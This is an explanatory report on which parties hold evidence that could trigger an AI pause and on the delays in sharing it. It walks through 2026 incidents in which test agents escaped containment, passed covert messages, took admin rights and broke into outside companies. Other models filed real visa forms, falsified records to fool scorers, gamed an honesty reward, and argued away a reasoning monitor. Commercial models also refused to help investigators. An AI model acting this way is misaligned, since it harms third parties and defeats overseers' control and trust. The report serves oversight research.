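# Who holds the data that could trigger an AI pause, and how fast it can be shared

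## What a pause decision needs to know, and where the delays arise

An AI pause is a temporary halt to AI training, to a model's use, or to the computers that run it. An automatic pause begins when a condition set in advance is met, without new debate about whether to act. Automatic pauses matter most for AI agents, which run code, log in to online services and carry out long tasks with little supervision, because a misbehaving agent can do its damage before a court or regulator can assemble a case file.

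A person or program has to check the condition for a pause against evidence, which is rarely all in one place. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers leaves traces in the logs of the company that trained it, with the firm that rents out the computers, and on the machines it entered. Any of these traces may look harmless alone. A pause signal is an observation that, alone or with others, would count as a reason to start a pause. Its holder is the party whose systems record it first and who decides whether anyone else learns of it.

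### What a pause can halt

The most familiar target of a pause is a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and because early evidence suggested that a coming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. A pause can also cover only some inference, the running of models that already exist. Straight after the breach, OpenAI stopped inference runs inside its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then let workloads resume one at a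 time as it judged them safe.

A developer can also withdraw a model from its customers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after an order from the US government. A narrower option is to block particular actions while the model keeps running. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) points out that a model by itself only produces output. When a model writes a request to send an email, an ordinary program with access to the account sends it. Whoever controls that program can prevent this by revoking a password, closing the account or cutting the connection.

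The least precise target for a pause is the data center, which houses the chips that train and run models. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as possible controls. They judged that building-level controls face no technological hurdles, but that controls inside chips lack even working prototypes. With either kind of control, authorities must know where the hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. The right target also depends on whether a dangerous model already exists, because stopping the next training run would not stop copies that are already running.

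The simplest designs for a pause assume that one organisation controls all of this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends "tripwire capabilities", abilities so dangerous that if a model shows them, development or deployment must halt until the project has effective safeguards. Any worried member of staff could trigger a first halt through a named contact, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. That works for a single project that runs its own tests and owns its computers. Outside such a project, Perez observes, control over an agent is spread among many actors, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The evidence needed to decide on a pause is also spread among many actors.

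### Who holds the records

Six kinds of party matter to a pause decision. Developers train the models, and frontier developers, which train the most capable ones, can record what a model wrote and which tools it called. Cloud providers rent out the computers and see accounts, bills, network traffic and chip load. Chip makers design the processors and know who they shipped them to, but not always where they ended up. Security firms monitor their customers' networks and compare traces of many attacks. Victims have the logs of the machines an attacker touched. Governments gather intelligence, receive any reports required by law, and can order other parties to stop.

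Much of what these parties hold is telemetry, which is data a system sends automatically about its own activity, such as logins, network connections or chip use. Outsiders see little of it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 14 practitioners from security, intelligence and AI safety to examine how far investigators could detect an AI system outside human control from public sources. It concluded that investigators can find anomalies in public sources but cannot detect a loss of control as it happens from those sources alone. Many of the most informative traces, such as model telemetry and the logs of the interfaces through which software calls a model, are private. The cloud providers and interface vendors that can see these traces are not the organisations now watching for AI safety risks. Outsiders also see less as agents move from the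 cloud onto their owners' machines. These conclusions are judgements based on interviews and literature, and were not tested on a confirmed case. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly concluded from a survey of monitoring practice that no single actor can see every potential indicator of harm.

A company can hold a log for months before anyone searches it. Sidhu and colleagues describe the layers of monitoring that AI providers use. Fast classifiers, which are small programs that sort text into harmless and suspect, screen a model's inputs and outputs. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine the exchanges that the first layer flagged. Other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that the fast classifiers cannot recognise. The company has the evidence of such a failure as soon as it is logged, but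 nobody there knows about it until the next review.

Automated monitors miss some signals. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This shows that a large share of problems can first reach a provider as complaints. The figure covers production incidents in general, so it can't be used to estimate how often monitors would miss a rogue agent.

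An automatic pause needs evidence in real time, meaning within seconds or minutes, without waiting for a person to write a report. In practice, the data holder, or someone the holder has given access, needs a program that reads the telemetry as it arrives. Holders are often unwilling to give that access. When two members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI about the July breach, the company told them about its plans for automated shutdown but did not supply the logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

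### Sharing, reporting and response

People often conflate three activities that move or use such evidence. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, defines each one separately.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. For example, a developer might warn its rivals about a new way around safety filters. Sharing usually happens before any particular harm, and it depends on trust, because firms stop contributing if they expect a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a commercial advantage.

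An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Information normally flows one way, from company to government, and the duty to report usually comes from law. The deadlines that Sidhu and colleagues collect are far from real time. The EU's AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European definition also requires that harm has already happened, so a near miss would not count.

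Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The affected developer's technical, legal and security staff usually lead, with outside specialists and sometimes government agencies. The Forum calls this work "real-time", meaning that people do it while the incident is still unfolding, which is a looser sense than an automatic pause requires. In *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, organisations that use AI systems disable the affected applications, while AI providers revoke access, isolate the servers that answer requests or restore an earlier version of a model. Organisations under attack may first need help to identify the attack.

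The party able to carry out a pause may depend on a warning from somebody else. Under reporting rules, that warning arrives late and goes to an authority that may be unable to carry out a pause. Sharing can be faster, but it is voluntary. The Forum warns against combining the two carelessly, because firms will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to new reporting duties. It also argues for narrow definitions of a reportable incident and for deadlines that leave time for analysis. Its members are the companies that such rules would bind, so this advice serves their interests. It also warns that a duty to report does not ensure that anyone can act on the report, which is harder to attribute to self-interest.

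### Adding up the delay

A simple sum helps show where time is lost between the start of a dangerous activity and its end. The sum is a bookkeeping aid and does not come from any statute or technical standard.

Total delay = time to detect + time to attribute + time to share + time to decide + time to halt

Detection ends when a person or program picks up the signal. Attribution is working out which model, account or organisation caused the event. Sharing is getting the evidence from its holder to a party that can act, including the hours lawyers spend deciding whether to send it. The decision follows, and the halt lasts from the order until the computation stops.

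Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital notices after six hours, and investigators need four days to find out which company's model and which account were behind the attack. Passing the evidence on takes twelve hours, the developer deliberates for five hours, and engineers take another hour to shut the agent down. These numbers are invented. The second column of figures shows what happens if the developer installs a much faster off-switch, and the third shows what happens if investigators find the source in half the time.

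| Step | Starting case | Faster halt | Faster attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Attribute | 96 hours | 96 hours | 48 hours |
| Share | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Decide | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Halt | 1 hour | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Total | 120 hours | 119 hours 1 minute | 72 hours |

The off-switch is sixty times faster and saves less than 1 percent of the total. Halving attribution saves 40 percent.

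OpenAI has given figures for some of these steps within the company. It says that its newer monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down.

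Together these come to about an hour. Attribution and sharing add little time, because the company is monitoring its own jobs on its own research systems and knows which model is running. The hour starts only when the monitors flag the activity, which may be well after the activity began, and it applies only to work that the monitors cover. OpenAI says that before the summer of 2026 its monitoring concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. Activity in an unmonitored run could go undetected indefinitely. Wider coverage would require more computing power, and OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that it monitors.

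The total delay also depends on the stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* pairs research with containment in closed test environments, internal deployment with close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse. Once customers run a model inside their own products, the developer no longer sees everything the model's output causes, so attribution and sharing add to the delay again.

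The five steps do not always happen in order. A victim often cannot attribute an attack alone because a cloud provider or developer holds the name behind the account, so some sharing has to come before attribution. A victim can also act before it knows the source. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Removing an intruder protects the victim's network, but the model may still be running elsewhere, and only someone who knows the source can halt it.

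Deciding faster can also do harm, because a quick decision on thin evidence will sometimes shut down a harmless system that other people depend on. Perez argues that the law should weigh the risk of stopping too much together with the risk of stopping too little. OpenAI's half-hour rule favors stopping, since the activity is supposed to stop if staff are still unsure when the half hour ends.

### Three questions for any incident

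People deciding on a pause need to know who saw the signal, when the holder's systems recorded it, and when somebody read it. If there was a long gap between the recording and the reading, the holder needs to improve its own monitoring, since a new sharing agreement would not have shortened that delay.

Sometimes nobody else needed to see the data, because the holder could identify the source and stop it alone. In other cases the holder lacked a small piece of information that another company already had, such as who owned one account or where one group of servers was located.

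Anyone deciding on a pause needs to know who had the technical means to stop the system and the right to use them. Perez sorted reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. In 632 cases a stop had been possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. Deepfakes and similar content, which his coding rules counted as legal gaps, account for much of those totals, and the database by design collects things that went wrong. In the roughly one-tenth of incidents involving agentic systems, the missing element was usually the technical ability to stop the system instead.

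## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: two companies with half the evidence each

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face recorded what the intruder did on its machines but could not tell whose model was behind it. OpenAI had records of the agents' messages and reasoning and could switch them off, but did not know that they had attacked another company. The two firms discovered on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that they were investigating the same incident.

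OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of the agents' abilities. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model that it never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use with stronger safeguards, played a smaller part.

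### Three warnings before the attack

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software service, and saw agents reaching the internet when their tasks did not allow it. Agents had been leaving each other notes in that service since May 12. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who later handled its July 5 security incident did not know about the message exchange or grasp its significance.

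The agents gained administrator rights over the internal service on June 26. The next day, a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and they too found the agents passing messages through the service. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI has not given their reasons, but a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, which made the alert harder to interpret than it would have been elsewhere.

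Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and knocked it out. A second alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had taken over the whole service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. On July 6 it told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

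So OpenAI had already interrupted the tests once, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It restarted them because it had repaired the flaw, and the rebuild had also wiped the agents' messages. But the agents still tended to look for a way out and tell each other about it. Shortly after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC), agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

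### When Hugging Face noticed

The attack developed between July 9 and July 13. On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. On July 10, they found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. At 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, they first extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon they were running their own commands there, and in less than 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

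Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests some time from Monday, July 13 to Wednesday, July 15. The company also wrote that the intruder had spread through its systems "over a weekend", and that it had since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The traces therefore probably built up over the weekend without anyone acting on them until Monday at the earliest. Detection took between two and five days from the first leak of data.

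It is unclear how much Hugging Face's response helped end the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, but they could not establish why so many ended at once. Part of the attack may have ended without anyone deciding to stop it.

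After learning of the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, and ran it on its own machines.

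### Five days in July

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, it wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that it did not know which model the system used. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open model with no restrictions, but did not mention the possibility of a developer's own test. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an autonomous agent system.

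OpenAI read the disclosure and wrote to Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies holding the evidence were now in contact, but neither had any reason to suggest comparing logs.

At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's security monitor raised an alert about unusual activity by the internal software service's accounts. At first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created a new administrator account.

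On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service, which the agents had used to store files. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, traces OpenAI's realisation that its agents were the intruders to this reply. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

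### What matched, and what each side lacked

Three pieces of evidence linked the two investigations. Both companies had the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the outside storage account that OpenAI was examining, along with the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's internal software service.

The matching credentials alone were not conclusive, since more than one attacker can get hold of the same credential. OpenAI took the match to mean only that the two incidents might be the same. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to a particular service inside OpenAI. Both companies had also traced the intruder to the same storage account.

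Hugging Face did not know which organisation was behind those traces. Its logs could show thousands of commands without identifying the model that wrote them, and even if it had known the organisation's name, it could not have switched the model off. OpenAI has not said when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether an outsider could have recognised it. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on July 16, it was missing very little of what it needed to identify the organisation.

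OpenAI was missing much less of the evidence. Its systems held the agents' messages, including live Hugging Face credentials that agents had posted at 05:04 on July 11, 26 minutes after the first leak. OpenAI therefore had the evidence that identified both the attacker and the victim for nine days before anyone at the company made the connection. Hugging Face's reply confirmed the link, but OpenAI could have found it without outside help if its internal monitoring had been better.

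### The other holders

JFrog knew from July 6 that its product had a serious flaw. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's release notes later listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A supplier can repair a reported flaw without learning that AI agents found it and used it to take over a system, which was the important fact for a decision on a pause.

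Modal's customer had some of the earliest traces outside OpenAI. Agents were running code in its application from the morning of July 9, almost two days before the first leak at Hugging Face. Modal's own platform remained intact, so Modal may have seen little more than one customer's busy machine. From July 9 to July 13, the agents also used an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The service's logs could show when somebody logged in and what they uploaded, but the agents used genuine credentials that had leaked onto the internet.

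According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI eventually counted four accounts its models had entered on four public services. It said it would notify the services' owners directly. The public learned only on July 28 that Modal's customer was involved.

Forlini also reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the commercial models that had refused to help Hugging Face. Some of the attack commands had therefore passed through a rival frontier developer's systems before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Anthropic's filters flagged the commands as possible misuse, but Anthropic could not have told from them which company's agents had written them. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by July 16. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, so it is unclear when the bureau learned of the attack or whether it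 had anything to add. Regulators in California and the EU had no part in the match.

### How far the reconstructions reach

On July 27, Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the attack, which grouped about 17,600 actions into 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. More than a quarter came in the two days before the first leak, so the total includes preparations as well as the break-in. Saturday, July 11, accounts for 44 percent.

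By these figures, most of the attack happened before the Monday when Hugging Face may first have noticed it. A weekend's delay would matter less against a human intruder, who would need to sleep. Forlini reported that most of the individual actions failed, so a defender had to pick out the few successful steps from many failed ones.

Some of the evidence from OpenAI's side comes from outside researchers. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs over six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

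The reviewers' access had limits. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, so they could not check why the early warnings had led nowhere. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they wrote that the text notes any removal important to their conclusions. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also needed three visits, because the first sets of transcripts were incomplete, and received a fuller set only in mid-August. Even with a cooperative company, independent reviewers did not get a good view of the evidence until a month after the attack.

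The reviewers also found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record to fool the program that scored their tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, an automatic pause that relied on a model's transcript would need a second record that the model could not write to, such as a log of network traffic.

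### The delay in days

The incident can now fill in the five steps of the delay sum.

| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion between July 13 and 15 | 2 to 5 days from the first leak |
| Attribute | The two companies matched their records on July 20 | 5 to 7 days from detection |
| Share | They exchanged the decisive details on July 20 | Less than a day |
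| Decide | OpenAI began stopping test runs on July 19 | 5 hours 34 minutes from its own alert |
| Halt | OpenAI shut down the tests, then the research model and its relatives, from July 19 to 29 | 10 days |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, a day before it knew about the link to Hugging Face, because its own monitor had raised an alarm. It then learned from Hugging Face's evidence how serious the matter was, and much wider shutdowns followed.

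Those shutdowns were slow, and finding every copy took longer than matching the evidence. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on July 20. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version, which had seen little use.

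At least four days passed between detection and attribution in July, counting from the end of July 15 to the start of July 20. That is about 10,000 times as long as the 35-second halt that OpenAI announced for its Control Room system in November 2026. Even if the system had existed in July, it could not have acted on Hugging Face's discovery during those days, because nobody knew which jobs to stop.

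Control Room might have helped more with the slow shutdowns. It connects all the research jobs in which a model produces output, including training and testing, so staff should no longer have to hunt for copies. But it covers only OpenAI's research systems, so anything the agents had left on other companies' servers would have stayed there until the owners removed it. There is also reason for caution because TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier kill switch failed in a separate incident that September.

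OpenAI believes that its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the team would have had ample time to prevent it, even allowing for the half-hour that staff now have to rule out a false alarm and the 35 seconds a halt takes. This would not have required attribution across companies. But OpenAI improved these monitors using what it had learned about this behavior, so they would be expected to do well on this case, and the next incident may look different.

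### If OpenAI had shared the June 27 alert

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, early enough to be a useful warning, but it concerned scanning inside OpenAI's own network. Sharing it with Hugging Face would not have given the company anything to search for or an account to close.

A thorough review of earlier activity might have turned up something more useful. On May 26, OpenAI's agents had used six exposed Hugging Face user credentials to create material on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but from a warning about it Hugging Face would at least have learned that OpenAI's agents were misusing its accounts. Closing those accounts probably would not have hindered the later attack, since the agents found a batch of 14 working credentials on July 10.

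Telling JFrog sooner would have helped only a little. If responders had found the administrator takeover on June 27, JFrog could have heard about the first flaw nine days earlier, but the agents escaped in July through a separate flaw that nobody had yet discovered.

Senior staff at OpenAI were best placed to use the alert. From it and the late-May observation, they would have learned that agents had been cooperating without permission for weeks and had repeatedly got around limits on their internet access. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But more information would not have guaranteed a different decision, since the company had proof of a takeover on July 5 and still restarted the tests two days later. To prevent the break-in, it would have had to keep the tests stopped until it had dealt with the agents' conduct as well as the flaw.

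### If Hugging Face had warned every developer at once

Hugging Face's public post of July 16 contained no hostname, account name or network address that other developers could search for in their own records. If Hugging Face had privately sent threat indicators, including the hostname and the storage account, to all frontier developers on the day it detected the intrusion, OpenAI would probably have quickly traced the intrusion to itself. The match could then have come between July 13 and July 15, five to seven days earlier than it did.

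This assumes Hugging Face had the right traces ready on the first day, which nobody has confirmed. Its analysis took hours once it had a model that would do the work, so the second day may be more realistic. Each developer would also have had to search its internal testing records, as Anthropic later did, and not only its customers' accounts.

The warning would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack was over by July 13. But it could have spared OpenAI much of what followed. From July 13 to July 19, agents kept attacking OpenAI's research systems and eventually gained administrator access to a whole cluster. On July 19, agents running a different research model found material left by the earlier attackers and used it to regain control of the software service. A cleanup on July 14 or 15 might have removed that material. Modal's customer and the owner of the storage account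 could also have learned sooner that their systems had been misused.

Hugging Face had reasons not to share the evidence. It saw keeping attacker data and credentials on its own systems as an advantage of running its own model. It could have addressed most of that concern by sending the hostname and account name without the credentials.

A much smaller change would have saved three days. When OpenAI wrote on July 17 to ask whether its data was safe, Hugging Face could have replied with those two names, if it had them by then, and asked whether OpenAI recognised either.

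## Anthropic's search of its own records: what developers hold and what they miss

OpenAI's admission on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own records for anything similar. The review began on July 23 with 141,006 runs of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Staff saw signs that some models had accessed the internet, and stopped all cyber tests the same day. By July 24 they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

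OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare evidence before either understood what had happened. Anthropic already had transcripts showing which model had acted and what it had done, but nobody had read them to find that out. The search took about a day once it began.

Anthropic kept searching and disclosed more cases in September and October.

| What happened | Date | Found | Made public | Time unread |
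|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | August | September 9 | 6 to 8 months |
| Three other models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Up to almost 4 months |
| A model filed a visa application on a live government site | May | Late September | October 9 | 4 to 5 months |
| A model filed 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | October 9 | 3 to 9 weeks |

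Anthropic gives only the month of the earliest break-ins in the second row. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places all three between April and July.

### The break-ins

All four break-ins happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. Anthropic didn't know this, and neither did Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

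Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automated defenses removed the package after roughly an hour, so an outsider detected the attack long before Anthropic did. But a package site has only an account and a file to examine, and these don't show that an AI model in a test was responsible.

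Anthropic notified the three victim organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

### Why later searches found more

The July search relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review, and found the January break-in among them.

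Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer reading. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

The visa applications came to light later in September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates these and other newly found cases as much less severe than the break-ins, so they do not contradict the earlier result. But a reader of only the September announcement could easily have thought the search was finished. A search for pause signals has to define what counts as serious, and records of cases below that threshold may go unread.

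*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 about the 20 visa applications. A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the forms were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments had failed to load. Cross's account is less well sourced, but it is consistent with Anthropic's earlier warning to its testing partners that agents often look for another way to finish a task when the intended target is offline.

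Nineteen of the 20 visa applications date from August, after the first break-ins had become public and while Anthropic was tightening its tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company has since narrowed models' access to live websites during tests. The same review found that another model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip.

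Anthropic did not name the agencies in its public report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names protects them but gives other agencies less to look for in their own records. The White House responded by telling AI companies that such notifications were mandatory.

Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute publicly reported a separate case on August 4. They had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, confirms that in nine of the institute's 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A developer is therefore not always the first to spot its model's misconduct, even before a customer is involved.

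### What a developer can see, and how soon

A developer has more kinds of evidence about its models than anyone else, but each kind shows something different. Some evidence bears on intent, meaning what a model or its user is trying to do, while other evidence shows capability or actual harm. The timings below assume that the developer has kept its logging on and has a program reading the logs.

| Evidence | How soon it is available | What it shows |
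|---|---|---|
| Training and test logs | During the run | Harm, if the model has reached real systems; bad habits forming in training |
| Capability test results | Hours or days, once enough runs finish | Capability, without showing that the model would use it |
| The model's written reasoning | As the model writes it | Intent, but unreliably |
| Customer accounts and prompts | As the customer uses the model | The user's intent; rarely the harm that follows |
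| Classifier alerts | Seconds | Attempted misuse, with some false alarms |
| Internal agents' actions | Seconds with live monitoring, otherwise at the next review | Harm or an attempt at it |
| Access to model weights | Seconds, if the system logs each access | Possible theft, but not what the thief does next |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. If that happens, the developer may have no evidence about the copy beyond its own access logs.

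Developers can act quickly on what they find in training logs. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed an early Mythos model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version. Neither behavior had harmed anyone, and no one outside the company could have seen them.

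The test transcripts were just as accessible, but Anthropic usually had automated tools check only a sample of them afterwards. The seven runs behind the four break-ins each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so even a monitor that took an hour to raise an alarm might have stopped some of them before they did damage.

Developers can combine the text of a customer's conversations with account details and patterns of use. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cyber operations that it had found and disrupted over six months, including some by suspected state-backed groups and criminals. Prompts can show a user's purpose more clearly than a victim's network logs can, but the developer may never learn whether the attack worked.

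Classifiers give the fastest warning, but Anthropic had switched them off for the tests because they would have blocked the hacking the tests were meant to measure. It later found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked the three break-ins from those tests that it disclosed in July.

### When the model's reasoning misleads

A model's written reasoning seems to be the best evidence of its intent, and Anthropic treated it that way in July. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed a date in 2026. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values.

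By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now describes the original reasoning as biased towards finishing the task, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

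The research model's decision to stop is also weaker evidence than it first seemed, because the model continued the attack in most cases when researchers reran it from earlier points.

The bias can mislead monitors too. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A pause trigger based on written reasoning would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most. A trigger based on actions, such as connecting to a public address during a supposedly offline test, does not depend on the model's explanation.

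Anthropic has now built such a trigger, a classifier that monitors tests for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This automatic pause covers a single task and needs no evidence from another company. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in the break-ins, though it already knew what that behavior looked like when it tested them.

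### Anthropic's account of its monitoring

Anthropic concedes that it had neglected the monitoring of tests, especially those run in other companies' environments. Human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so models continued to train on those tasks. Anthropic's pre-release checks had also failed to reveal misbehavior as severe as the break-ins. The company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

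Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently. The company agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its staff share confidential information. The agreement initially covered eight weeks and could be extended.

### Where a developer has little or nothing to read

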